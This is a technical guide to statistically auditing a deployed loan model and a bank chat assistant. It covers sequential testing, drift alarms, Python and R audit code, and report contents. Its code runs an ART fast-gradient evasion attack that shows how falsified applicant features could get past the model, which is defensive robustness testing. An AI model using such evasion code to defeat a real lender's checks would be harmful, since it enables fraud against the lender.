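Repeating a test as data arrive also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a model's true accuracy is exactly 0.80, and an auditor tests whether it differs from 0.80. A single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the auditor instead tests all the outcomes so far after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate is about 19%. If the testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually.

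Statisticians have warned about checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data since at least the 1940s, when William Feller saw it in research on extrasensory perception. The warnings have had little effect. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to doing this.

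An auditor could use a Bonferroni correction here too, by dividing the permitted error among the looks. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tried allotting 61% of the permitted error to the first look, 15% to the second, 7% to the third and so on. The resulting bounds were looser than those from the betting method described next, because the Bonferroni correction does not account for the overlap in data between successive looks.

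### Evidence as a betting account

Anytime-valid inference lets an auditor check the data as often as they like and stop for any reason. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a game in which the auditor bets against the claim being tested.

Suppose the claim is that the loan model is right at least 80% of the time. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets all their money on each case, at odds that would be fair if the accuracy were exactly 0.80. One such bet multiplies the money by 2 when the model is wrong and by 0.75 when it is right. At an accuracy of 0.80, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain, and at a higher accuracy they can expect to lose.

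If the account grows anyway, that is evidence against the claim. In this example, the model is wrong about six of nine applicants:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Account | $2.00 | $1.50 | $3.00 | $6.00 | $4.50 | $9.00 | $18.00 | $13.50 | $27.00 |

By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, the account has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20 if the claim is true. The auditor can therefore check the account after every case and reject the claim once the account reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim.

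The size of the bets affects how quickly the account grows. The multipliers of 2 and 0.75 come from comparing an accuracy of 0.60 with one of 0.80 (0.40/0.20 and 0.60/0.80). If the true accuracy is 0.60, the account typically reaches $20 after about 30 cases. If it is 0.75, the account tends to shrink even though the claim is false, so an account that never reaches $20 doesn't show that the claim is true. Smaller bets would work better at an accuracy of 0.75.

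The auditor can also open a separate betting account against each possible accuracy. The accuracies whose accounts are still below $20 form a confidence sequence, which is a confidence interval that remains valid however often the auditor checks the results. It is usually wider than an ordinary interval from the same data.

### Letting results guide the search

Suppose the chat assistant gets two questions about early repayment wrong, and the auditor then asks more on that subject. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting score no longer estimates the assistant's accuracy on all questions, so the auditor can't use it to test the bank's claim of 90% accuracy.

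*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether every sizeable group of cases meets a minimum accuracy. A group below the minimum is a failure mode. In the paper's experiments, a group was sizeable if it made up at least 5% of cases.

Before each case, the auditor picks a group, draws a case from it at random and bets that the system will do badly. If the claim is true, the account won't grow on average whichever groups the auditor picks, so the auditor can use earlier results to choose the next group. The auditor must not handpick cases within a group, though, because a few impossible questions could make a good system fail the audit.

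An auditor who doesn't win may just be bad at finding faults, so Zhou and colleagues add a second account to test whether the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases. Betting with this account starts at case m, and the bets are that the groups the auditor picks are good enough. The system passes if the second account reaches $20, and fails if the first one does. No valid test can usefully settle whether the strategy will find a failure mode before case m, because the auditor might still find one within the budget.

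A pass means only that the audit's search strategy did not find a failure mode. It would show that no failure mode exists only if the strategy were certain to find any existing one eventually, and even then only as the testing budget grows without limit.

One experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions to simulate a model that was weak in chemistry. An automated auditor retrained a set of small neural networks after each answer to predict where the next errors would be. It found the weakness much more often than auditors with strategies fixed in advance, which frequently passed the faulty model. When there was no weakness, none of the methods reported one. According to the paper's abstract, conclusions can be reached from as few as 20 cases, but the 15 to 25 cases reported in its results are for an auditor that already knew where the weakness was.

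The second experiment tested a real program that uses a language model to extract 28 kinds of information, such as housing problems, from hospital notes. The program's answers matched those of human readers 88% of the time, above the minimum of 83%, but 11 of the 28 categories fell below the minimum, and the worst matched only 58% of the time. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, which a test of average accuracy would have missed.

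The method would save the loan auditor little work, because the 500 outcomes are already known. It is more useful for auditing the chat assistant, because a person has to mark each answer. But if the auditor writes the questions instead of drawing them from real customers' messages, the result applies only to the auditor's mix of questions.

### Detecting a harmful shift as outcomes arrive

Betting methods can also monitor a model in use. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed an alarm for shifts that increase a model's errors, which ignores harmless ones:

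1. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate in the reference data.
2. Add a tolerance, such as five percentage points.
3. As new outcomes arrive, update a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, using a confidence sequence.
4. Raise the alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the loan model was wrong on about 16% of the 10,000 reference cases, the upper bound would be about 17%, and the alarm would sound once the lower bound passed 22%. The bank could instead use a fixed limit of 20% to match its claim.

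The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the user chooses. This guarantee requires independent cases and an error measure with an upper limit, but assumes nothing about the kind of drift. It also requires true outcomes for at least some cases, though these can arrive late. In a test on distorted images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points, the alarm went off consistently only when the digits were moved within the image. Blurring them did not consistently set it off, though to a person blurring looks at least as harmful.

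Averaging over the whole period makes the alarm slow to respond after a long run of good results. Suppose the loan model has an error rate of 16% for 5,000 cases and then 30%. The average would not pass 22% for another 3,750 cases, even with no allowance for chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case and raising the alarm when any of the tests signals a harmful shift. This weakens the guarantee to a minimum average gap between false alarms, which is only 20 cases if each test has a 5% error level, so the user needs a much stricter level. According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), which studies a related method, the expected delay in detecting a shift is shorter when the shift does more harm.

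### Detecting a harmful shift without outcomes

The loan auditor would wait years for most outcomes. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) instead use a second model, trained on past cases, to predict how large the first model's errors will be. The second model can be quite inaccurate, as long as it tends to give higher scores to the cases with the largest errors. They choose a cut-off on past data so that fewer than 20% of flagged cases are false flags, then monitor the share of new cases flagged.

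Suppose the second model flags 10% of the reference cases, made up of 8% with large errors and 2% flagged wrongly. If it now flags 20% of applicants, at least 18% should have large errors, as long as no more than 2% are flagged wrongly. The guarantee against false alarms depends on this assumption. If an advertising campaign attracted applicants who looked difficult but were easy to classify, wrong flags could rise to 12%, and the alarm would be false because the share with large errors would still be 8%.

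Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets by leaving groups out of the training data and gradually bringing them back. Their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results are not fully comparable, because each method had its own definition of a harmful shift.

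The method did less well on natural shifts. The researchers trained models to predict income from one US state's 2014 census data and applied them to other states and later years. The method raised few false alarms (1.9%) but detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, while the simpler method detected 1%. The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed shifts. Like the other methods that use only application forms, this one can't detect a pure concept shift.

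## How is the pipeline written in Python and in R?

An auditor can write the loan audit in under 100 lines of code, because free packages supply the statistical tests and the attacks. The two programs below follow the earlier pseudocode. They audit the simplified loan model with three features (missed payments, income and rent), each measured in standard deviations from its average. The bank and its files are invented. Both programs leave out the data checks and the comparison with logged predictions, which a real audit would need.

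Both programs read the same plan:

```json
{
  "minimum": 0.80,
  "cutoff": 0.5,
  "eps": 0.2,
  "mask": [0, 1, 1],
  "seed": 2026,
  "output": "run-01",
  "sha256": {
    "model.joblib": "...", "weights.csv": "...", "bank_features.py": "...",
    "reference.csv": "...", "current.csv": "..."
  }
}
```

Here `eps` is the perturbation budget, `mask` puts a 1 against each feature an applicant can falsify, and `sha256` lists the files' fingerprints.

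### The Python program

The bank trained its model with scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The program uses SciPy for its statistical tests and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) for its attack. According to PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*, the library covers evasion attacks (altered inputs), poisoning, model extraction and inference attacks, which reveal information about the training data. It works with scikit-learn, PyTorch, TensorFlow and several other frameworks.

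```python
# audit.py    Run with: python audit.py plan.json
import hashlib, json, platform, sys
from datetime import datetime, timezone
from importlib.metadata import version
from pathlib import Path

import joblib
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd
from scipy.stats import binomtest, ks_2samp
from art.attacks.evasion import FastGradientMethod
from art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn import (
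    ScikitlearnLogisticRegression)

# 1. Configuration: stop if any file has changed
plan = json.loads(Path(sys.argv[1]).read_text())
for name, expected in plan["sha256"].items():
    if hashlib.sha256(Path(name).read_bytes()).hexdigest() != expected:
        sys.exit(f"{name} does not match the plan")
out = Path(plan["output"] + "-python")
out.mkdir()                          # fails if the folder already exists
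np.random.seed(plan["seed"])         # for attacks that involve chance

# 2. Model wrapper: every test goes through predict()
from bank_features import make_features     # the bank's own code
model = joblib.load("model.joblib")

def predict(applications):
    x = make_features(applications).to_numpy()
    p = model.predict_proba(x)[:, 1]        # second column = default
    return x, p, (p >= plan["cutoff"]).astype(int)

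reference = pd.read_csv("reference.csv")
current = pd.read_csv("current.csv")        # unknown outcomes are blank
results = {}

# 3. Drift test (reports only)
ks = ks_2samp(reference["income"], current["income"])
results["drift_income"] = {"D": float(ks.statistic), "p": float(ks.pvalue)}

# 4. Performance test (decides the verdict)
known = current[current["defaulted"].notna()]
y = known["defaulted"].astype(int).to_numpy()
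x, p, label = predict(known.drop(columns="defaulted"))
right = label == y
ci = binomtest(int(right.sum()), len(y)).proportion_ci(method="wilson")
results["accuracy"] = {"value": float(right.mean()),
                       "low": float(ci.low), "high": float(ci.high)}

# 5. Attack: can defaulters whom the model flags get past it?
caught = (y == 1) & (label == 1)
art_model = ScikitlearnLogisticRegression(model=model)
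attack = FastGradientMethod(art_model, norm=np.inf, eps=plan["eps"])
x_adv = attack.generate(x=x[caught], mask=np.array(plan["mask"]))
evaded = model.predict_proba(x_adv)[:, 1] < plan["cutoff"]
results["attack"] = {
    "success_rate": float(evaded.mean()),
    "robust_accuracy": float((right.sum() - evaded.sum()) / len(y))}

# 6. Verdict, stored results and run manifest
low, high = results["accuracy"]["low"], results["accuracy"]["high"]
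results["verdict"] = ("supported" if low >= plan["minimum"] else
                      "not supported" if high < plan["minimum"] else
                      "not established")
pd.DataFrame({"id": known["id"].to_numpy(), "p": p, "label": label,
              "outcome": y}).to_csv(out / "rows.csv", index=False)
packages = ["numpy", "pandas", "scipy", "scikit-learn",
            "adversarial-robustness-toolbox"]
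manifest = {"plan": plan, "python": platform.python_version(),
            "time": datetime.now(timezone.utc).isoformat(),
            "packages": {n: version(n) for n in packages}}
(out / "results.json").write_text(json.dumps(results, indent=2))
(out / "manifest.json").write_text(json.dumps(manifest, indent=2))
```

If the model is right about 410 of the 500 applicants, the program reports a Wilson interval of 0.784 to 0.851 and a verdict of "not established". The earlier interval of 0.786 to 0.854 came from the Wald formula.

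Step 5 uses two parts of ART. A wrapper, described in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn*, computes the gradient of the loss for a logistic regression. The fast gradient method generalises FGSM to other kinds of budget. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation gives a default `eps` of 0.3, which is unrelated to what loan applicants can falsify, so the auditor has to set `eps`. Passing an array instead of a single number gives each feature its own limit.

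The attack changes the features directly rather than the applications. This is acceptable for these three, but not for a model with linked features such as the debt-to-income ratio, as explained earlier.

### The R program

The R program uses three packages written by overlapping groups of developers. DALEX wraps any model in a standard form, auditor examines the model's errors, and drifter compares old and new data. The program also needs a fourth package, reticulate, to call Python for ART and the bank's feature code.

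```r
# audit.R    Run with: Rscript audit.R plan.json
library(reticulate); library(auditor); library(drifter)
py_require(readLines("requirements.txt"))   # same Python packages as audit.py

# 1. Configuration: stop if any file has changed
plan <- jsonlite::read_json(commandArgs(TRUE)[1], simplifyVector = TRUE)
for (name in names(plan$sha256))
  if (digest::digest(name, algo = "sha256", file = TRUE) !=
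      plan$sha256[[name]]) stop(name, " does not match the plan")
out <- paste0(plan$output, "-r")
stopifnot(dir.create(out))

# 2. Model wrapper: R applies the formula to the bank's weights
bank  <- import_from_path("bank_features", path = ".")
w     <- read.csv("weights.csv")$value      # the intercept comes first
model <- list(b = w[1], w = w[-1])
predict_p <- function(model, x)
  plogis(model$b + as.vector(as.matrix(x) %*% model$w))
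features <- function(d) bank$make_features(d[names(d) != "defaulted"])

reference <- read.csv("reference.csv")
current   <- read.csv("current.csv")
known     <- current[!is.na(current$defaulted), ]
x         <- features(known)

# 3. Drift tests (report only)
drift <- calculate_covariate_drift(features(reference), features(current),
                                   bins = 20)
ks    <- ks.test(reference$income, current$income)

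# 4. Performance test, with a plot of the errors
explainer <- DALEX::explain(model, data = x, y = known$defaulted,
                            predict_function = predict_p,
                            label = "loan model", verbose = FALSE)
errors <- model_residual(explainer)
ggplot2::ggsave(file.path(out, "errors.pdf"),
                plot_residual(errors, variable = "income", smooth = TRUE))
p     <- predict_p(model, x)
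label <- as.integer(p >= plan$cutoff)
right <- label == known$defaulted
ci    <- prop.test(sum(right), length(right), correct = FALSE)$conf.int

# 5. Attack through ART, checked against the exact answer
art_sk  <- import("art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn")
evasion <- import("art.attacks.evasion")
target  <- art_sk$ScikitlearnLogisticRegression(
  model = import("joblib")$load("model.joblib"))
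attack  <- evasion$FastGradientMethod(target, norm = "inf", eps = plan$eps)
caught  <- known$defaulted == 1 & label == 1
x_old   <- as.matrix(x[caught, ])
x_adv   <- attack$generate(x = x_old, mask = array(plan$mask))
exact   <- sweep(x_old, 2, plan$eps * plan$mask * sign(model$w))
stopifnot(max(abs(x_adv - exact)) < 1e-5)
evaded  <- predict_p(model, x_adv) < plan$cutoff

# 6. Verdict, stored results and run manifest
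results <- list(
  drift_income = list(D = unname(ks$statistic), p = ks$p.value),
  accuracy = list(value = mean(right), low = ci[1], high = ci[2]),
  attack = list(success_rate = mean(evaded),
    robust_accuracy = (sum(right) - sum(evaded)) / length(right)),
  verdict = if (ci[1] >= plan$minimum) "supported" else
            if (ci[2] < plan$minimum) "not supported" else "not established")
r_packages <- c("DALEX", "auditor", "drifter", "reticulate")
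py_version <- import("importlib.metadata")$version
manifest <- list(plan = plan, r = R.version.string,
  time = format(Sys.time(), tz = "UTC", usetz = TRUE),
  packages = as.list(sapply(r_packages,
    function(n) as.character(packageVersion(n)))),
  python = import("platform")$python_version(),
  art = py_version("adversarial-robustness-toolbox"))
save <- function(object, file) jsonlite::write_json(object,
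  file.path(out, file), auto_unbox = TRUE, digits = NA, pretty = TRUE)
save(results, "results.json"); save(manifest, "manifest.json")
write.csv(drift, file.path(out, "drift.csv"), row.names = FALSE)
write.csv(data.frame(id = known$id, p, label, outcome = known$defaulted),
          file.path(out, "rows.csv"), row.names = FALSE)
```

The program reads the weights from a file instead of refitting the model in R. Scikit-learn's logistic regression penalises large weights by default and R's `glm` function does not, so refitting on the same training data would produce a different model.

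drifter measures how far two distributions fail to overlap. Biecek (2019), in *Concept Drift and Concept Shift Detection for Predictive Models*, defines the distance as

d = 1 − Σ min(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

where Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the shares of old and new cases in bin i. For the income bands in the section on drift, d is 1 − (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.10. The function returns no p-value, and d is above zero even when nothing has changed. With 20 equally full bins, chance alone gives about 0.025 for two sets of 10,000 cases and about 0.25 for two sets of 100. The program therefore runs a KS test as well.

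The package's most convenient function, `check_drift()`, doesn't suit this audit because it needs a second model trained on the new data, and the auditor has only 500 outcomes to train one on. `calculate_residuals_drift()` uses only the old model and compares its residuals (outcome minus predicted probability) on old and new cases. With 500 new cases and 10,000 old ones, it would return about 0.08 by chance.

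The auditor package plots the same residuals. If they increase with income, the model underestimates the risk of richer applicants, and average accuracy would not show this. Older tutorials may no longer match the package. The 2018 preprint, *auditor*, uses `audit()` to wrap a model, while the current instructions from ModelOriented, which publishes the package, use `DALEX::explain()`.

When R calls Python, reticulate turns an ordinary R vector into a Python list. ART needs an array, so the code passes `array(plan$mask)`. Whole numbers need an L after them, as in `32L`, or reticulate passes them to Python as floats.

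### Attacking a model that exists only in R

R has no well-known attack library comparable to ART, but a logistic regression hardly needs one because the `sweep` line in step 5 computes the worst change within the budget.

Suppose instead that the bank had trained a random forest in R. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has a wrapper for models it can only query. According to the ART documentation, this wrapper takes a prediction function, the shape of the input and the number of classes. The auditor can pass an R function as the prediction function. `FastGradientMethod` needs gradients, so it won't work with this wrapper, and the auditor would have to choose a query-only attack such as HopSkipJump. Every query then goes from Python to R and back, which makes the attack slow.

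### Other packages, by job

| Job | Python | R |
|---|---|---|
| Compare reference and current data | Evidently (ready-made reports), Alibi Detect (tests of whole cases, such as MMD) | drifter, coldrift, dsos |
| Estimate accuracy without outcomes | NannyML | One line: `mean(pmax(p, 1 - p))` |
| Detect drift case by case | River | datadriftR |
| Test extrapolation and subgroups | Ordinary code around `predict` | stressor |
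| Attack a classifier | ART, Foolbox, TextAttack | ART through reticulate |
| Test a language model | Inspect | vitals |

Among the Python monitoring packages, Evidently suits a scheduled audit of the loan model because it compares two tables and produces a report that non-programmers can read. NannyML would give an estimate for the 9,500 applicants without outcomes, though such estimates are weak under concept shift. River includes stream detectors such as ADWIN and Page-Hinkley.

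Among the attack libraries, ART covers the widest range of models. Foolbox concentrates on neural networks, and TextAttack rewrites sentences to fool text classifiers.

In R, *coldrift* (Auti, 2026) checks one column at a time, so it would miss a change in how features combine. Kamulete's dsos tests whether new data are worse. *stressor* (Haycock and Bean, 2024) offers tests of how a model extrapolates and how accurate it is on chosen subgroups. It also gives R users access to PyCaret, a Python library that tunes models automatically, so it needs a working Python installation.

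These packages differ greatly in age:

| Package | Version | Released | Licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vitals | 0.4.0 | 2 September 2026 | MIT | Couch (2026), in *Large Language Model Evaluation* |
| coldrift | 0.1.1 | 29 January 2026 | MIT | Auti |
| ART | 1.20.1 | 7 July 2025 | MIT | pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* |
| stressor | 0.2.0 | 1 May 2024 | MIT | Haycock and Bean |
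| auditor | 1.3.5 | 30 October 2023 | GPL-2 or GPL-3 | Gosiewska, Biecek and colleagues (2023), in *auditor* |
| drifter | 0.2.1 | 31 May 2019 | GPL-2 or GPL-3 | Biecek |

The MIT licence allows almost any use. The GPL also lets an auditor run the code freely, but a firm that distributes a program built on that code generally has to offer the program under the GPL too. drifter is old, but an auditor could rewrite its distance formula in a few lines.

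### Testing the chat assistant

The UK AI Security Institute created Inspect, a Python framework for testing language models. Its R port is vitals. A test in vitals combines a dataset of questions and target answers, a solver that answers the questions, and a scorer that grades the solver's answers.

```r
library(vitals)
task <- Task$new(
  dataset = questions,          # columns "input" and "target"
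  solver  = bank_assistant,     # a function the auditor writes
  scorer  = model_graded_qa(),  # a language model marks the answers
  epochs  = 5                   # ask every question five times
)
task$eval()
```

The package's ready-made solver, `generate()`, sends each question straight to a language model. That would test the model without the rest of the bank's assistant, so the auditor should write their own solver. The built-in scorers can mark an answer "partially correct", so the auditor has to specify in the plan whether such an answer counts towards the bank's 90%.

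vitals writes its logs in Inspect's file format, according to tidyverse, the group of R developers behind it. An auditor can therefore open an R test in Inspect's log viewer, or move to Python later without losing old results. The port was originally separate from Inspect itself, but version 0.4.0 includes two solvers that run Python Inspect to test the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. By default they put the agent in a Docker container, a sealed-off software environment, and discard it after each question. As Couch notes, users on Linux can choose to run the agent directly on their own machine. After the incidents described earlier, an auditor shouldn't.

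### Which attack tools do developers still maintain?

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, August 2026) shares an author with the study of 43 audit requirements, but examines the tools themselves. The team started with 11 known tools, searched GitHub with 43 terms and screened 334 candidates by hand. They kept 17 of these, for a total of 28 tools. They called a tool active if its main branch had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026.

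Five tools were active (ART, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart), 22 were inactive and one, PromptBench, was archived. Popularity was a poor guide to whether a tool was active. CleverHans had the most stars on GitHub, over 6,400, but nobody had changed its main branch since 2023.

| Tool | Attacks | Last change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 74 | 2025 | Active |
| Foolbox | 55 | 2024 | Inactive |
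| TextAttack | 16 | 2025 | Inactive |
| AutoAttack | 4 | 2023 | Inactive |

The estimated median time from a tool's first change to inactivity was 40.63 months. The paper also gives a median of 34.7 months without explaining the difference. The gap is almost exactly 180 days, so the shorter figure probably measures the time to a tool's last change, and the longer one the time until the tool met the definition of inactive.

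Owotogbe and colleagues stress that an inactive tool may still work well. AutoAttack is a good example because researchers use it to compare defences, and scores from different years would not be comparable if its developers kept changing the attacks. Inactivity is riskier for a tool like TextAttack, which has to keep up with new versions of the libraries it depends on.

An active tool may also call an inactive one. SecML-Torch can run some attacks in its own code or through Foolbox, according to its *secmlt.adv.evasion package*. The auditor should record which code ran. Running both versions of the same attack is also an easy way to look for mistakes.

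Evasion attacks make up 89.1% of the attacks that the 28 tools support, so an auditor worried about poisoning or model extraction has far fewer to choose from. Only 17.9% of the tools mainly target traditional models such as the bank's regression, while 46.4% mainly target deep learning.

The study doesn't cover R, because the researchers searched only Python repositories. They ranked the repositories by stars and kept only the first ten results for each search term, so they may have missed small tools. Developers who have updated a tool recently can still be slow to fix problems. ART's developers took 173 days on average to close a reported issue.

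### Freezing the software

An audit program can stop working, or return different numbers, when somebody updates a package. For example, version 1.20.0 of ART dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, two older frameworks, along with the attacks that worked only with them, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. An auditor who had tested an MXNet model with version 1.19 could not repeat the test after updating. Auditors also can't assume that everyone has the same version. Over one recent quarter, 1.20.1 accounted for 62.8% of ART's downloads by pepy.tech's count, which includes downloads by automated systems.

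The remedy is to pin every version:

1. In Python, run `pip freeze > requirements.txt`, which lists the exact version of each installed package. In R, `renv::snapshot()` writes a similar file.
2. Build a container from these files, so that the operating system's libraries and the versions of Python and R stay fixed too.
3. Record the container's fingerprint as well as its name, because its publisher can put new contents under an old name.
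4. Keep a copy of the container, in case a package disappears from the internet.

Pinning package versions matters for the model as well as the tests. Scikit-learn doesn't guarantee that a model saved under one version will load under another or behave the same way, so the auditor should use the version the bank uses.

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording a tool's exact version, its settings, its known limitations and whether anyone still maintained it on the day of the audit. But a container can't keep the credit bureau's score or a hosted language model from changing.

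### Testing the tests

A program that runs without an error message may still be wrong. Before the audit, the auditor can give it problems with known answers:

| Deliberate change | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Split the reference cases at random and compare the halves | The KS test finds significant drift in about one split in 20 |
| Add $5,000 to every current income | The KS test flags income |
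| Swap "default" and "repay" in the predictions | Accuracy falls from 0.82 to 0.18, and the verdict is "not supported" |
| Pass incomes in dollars instead of thousands | The comparison with logged predictions stops the run |
| Multiply the model's weights and intercept by 1,000 | The attack success rate stays the same |

The programs above would fail the last of these because of gradient masking, which would make ART leave many applications unaltered. The Python program would report the model as more robust than it is, while the R program would stop because ART's answer would no longer match the exact one. The auditor could add a similar check in Python, or use ART's `loss_gradient()` function to count the applicants whose gradients are all zero.

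The attack itself has a known answer for the applicant described earlier, who had z = 0.6:

```python
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression

toy = LogisticRegression().fit([[0, 0, 0], [1, 1, 1]], [0, 1])
toy.coef_ = np.array([[2.0, -1.0, 0.5]])    # replace the fitted weights
toy.intercept_ = np.array([0.0])
x = np.array([[0.2, -0.1, 0.2]])            # z = 0.6

attack = FastGradientMethod(ScikitlearnLogisticRegression(model=toy), eps=0.2)
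for mask, z in [([1, 1, 1], -0.1), ([0, 1, 1], 0.3)]:
    x_adv = attack.generate(x=x, mask=np.array(mask))
    assert abs(toy.decision_function(x_adv)[0] - z) < 1e-5
```

The two expected values of z come from the earlier hand calculation. Reversing the mask would make the second check fail.

### Do both languages give the same numbers?

Running both programs on the same files can expose mistakes in either one. The auditor first compares the two `rows.csv` files. The probabilities should agree to at least nine decimal places if `weights.csv` holds the unrounded weights. If the bank had rounded them to two decimals, an applicant near the cut-off could receive different predictions from the two programs.

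Some differences come from the languages' default settings:

| Result | Source of the difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for accuracy | SciPy's default is an "exact" interval, and R's `prop.test` widens the Wilson interval slightly | Request the plain Wilson interval in both, as above |
| KS test | The two languages can calculate the p-value differently | Require the same D and allow a small difference in p |
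| Missing incomes | SciPy returns "not a number", and R drops the missing values without a warning | State in the plan how to treat them |
| Shuffles and bootstraps | The same seed produces different random numbers | Draw the samples once, save them and use them in both |
| Saved results | R's jsonlite package keeps only four decimals by default | Set `digits = NA` |

These differences are usually small. For 410 correct answers out of 500, `prop.test` gives 0.783 to 0.852 by default instead of 0.784 to 0.851. But the plan should name the method, because even a small difference can change the conclusion. A lower limit of 0.8004 supports the bank's claim, while one of 0.7996 doesn't.

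Agreement between the Python and R programs is limited evidence that they are correct, because both use the bank's feature code and the same 500 outcomes. An error in the code or the outcomes would affect both programs. Both also call ART, so comparing their attack results would be a weak test of ART. The exact formula in the R program is a better check because it doesn't depend on ART.

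## What should the audit report contain for outside reviewers?

The two programs produce a folder of files. A regulator, a court or another auditor who did not see the tests run needs a report that explains those files. The report must let them understand exactly what the bank claimed, rerun the tests, trace each conclusion to raw evidence, and see what the auditor did not test.

Suppose a report on the loan model stated only "accuracy 0.81, PSI 0.06, no significant concerns". A reader could not tell whether the 0.81 covers all applicants or only those who received loans, or how many cases it was calculated from. Providing all the code and data without an explanation would be little better, because the reader might need weeks to work out which numbers the verdict was based on.

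With the stored files, a reviewer can trace the accuracy in two lines of Python (with pandas loaded as `pd`):

```python
rows = pd.read_csv("run-01-python/rows.csv")
print((rows["label"] == rows["outcome"]).sum(), "of", len(rows))
```

If the report gives an accuracy of 0.81 on 500 cases, the check should print "405 of 500". A reported PSI would fail the same kind of check because the programs store the KS distance but not the PSI. An auditor who wants to report the PSI has to add it to the stored results first.

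### The parts of the report

Owotogbe and colleagues want an audit report to cover the objective, the evidence, the system and datasets, the findings and their limits, any fixes, the remaining risks, and the conditions for reproducing the results. They treat the auditor's independence and the timing of reassessment as separate requirements, but a reviewer needs to find both in the report. For the loan model, the entries might be as follows:

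| Part | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Scope | Accuracy on current applicants; covers the feature code, credit-bureau score, weights and 0.5 cut-off |
| Exclusions | Poisoning, model extraction, and the bureau's own formula |
| Access | Weights, feature code and logged predictions, for three weeks; no access to the bureau's program |
| System version | Fingerprints of the bank's files; the version number the bureau reported |
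| Data provenance | Who exported the cases, when and with what query; how the bank defines a default |
| Criteria | At least 0.80, with a 95% Wilson interval; fingerprint and date of the plan |
| Results | 405 of 500 correct; interval from 0.773 to 0.842 |
| Failed and abandoned tests | One run with incomes in the wrong units; a test on rejected applicants, abandoned because they have no outcomes |
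| Remediation | The bank corrected the income units, and the auditor repeated the run |
| Residual risk | Accuracy on rejected applicants is unknown; the head of lending has accepted this in writing |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027, or earlier if a listed event occurs |
| Auditor's interests | The bank chose the auditor and pays a fixed fee, whatever the verdict |

The entry on access should state how much time the auditors had as well as which files they could use, since an attack that failed after an afternoon's work is weaker evidence of a model's robustness than one that failed after a month's. Staufer, Yang and colleagues interviewed ten experts on AI evaluation for *Audit Cards* (2025). Several said that the time auditors need often conflicts with a company's wish to release its product quickly.

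The report should list all failed tests, both those the model failed and those that crashed. If the auditor ran the loan audit three times and reported only the third run, a reviewer could not rule out that the first two had produced unwelcome results. The programs do not overwrite existing folders, which makes such omissions easier to notice. If the auditor numbers the folders in order and the reviewer receives `run-01` and `run-03`, the auditor has to explain the missing `run-02`.

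The report should keep the original finding even after the bank tries to fix the problem. If the bank retrains the model in response to a poor result, the new model needs its own fingerprint and test. The auditor can't reuse the 500 known outcomes if the bank has studied the model's errors on them, because the bank may have adjusted the model to those cases.

The EU's AI Act provides a starting point for the expiry conditions. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance with the law or alters its intended purpose, as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This would cover a new use for the loan model, such as lending to small businesses. But the definition concerns changes to the system, and a recession could make the model inaccurate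 without anybody modifying it. The auditor therefore also needs conditions about the world, such as a rise in defaults among approved borrowers, and a final expiry date in case nobody notices that a condition has been met.

### One finding, written out

Each conclusion in the report should be a separate finding that a reader can follow without the rest. This one uses the invented case in which the model was right about 405 of the 500 applicants:

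| Field | Finding 1: accuracy on current applicants |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's accuracy on current applicants is at least 0.80 |
| Deciding evidence | Accuracy 0.81 on 500 cases; 95% interval 0.773 to 0.842 (`rows.csv`) |
| Supporting evidence | Applicants' incomes have changed: PSI 0.06, KS distance 0.10, p < 0.001, with 10,000 cases in each set (`results.json`) |
| Verdict | Not established |
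| Cause | Too few known outcomes; any effect of the income change on accuracy is unknown |
| Severity | Medium |
| Not tested | Applicants the bank rejected, and loans still being repaid |
| Next step | The lending team collects outcomes, and the auditor tests again at 5,900; until then, a loan officer reviews applicants with predicted risks between 0.4 and 0.6 |

Someone could choose among these results to support a preferred conclusion. The PSI suggests a stable population, the KS test detects a change, and accuracy is 0.81, which is above 0.80. The finding reports accuracy separately from the drift results because, under the plan, only accuracy decides the verdict.

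Writing "income drift has reduced accuracy" in the field for the cause would also claim more than the evidence shows. If the model scored 0.84 on the 10,000 reference cases, the fall to 0.81 has a 95% interval from about −0.005 to 0.065, so accuracy may not have fallen at all. Even if it did, a change in some other feature or in how people repay could be the cause.

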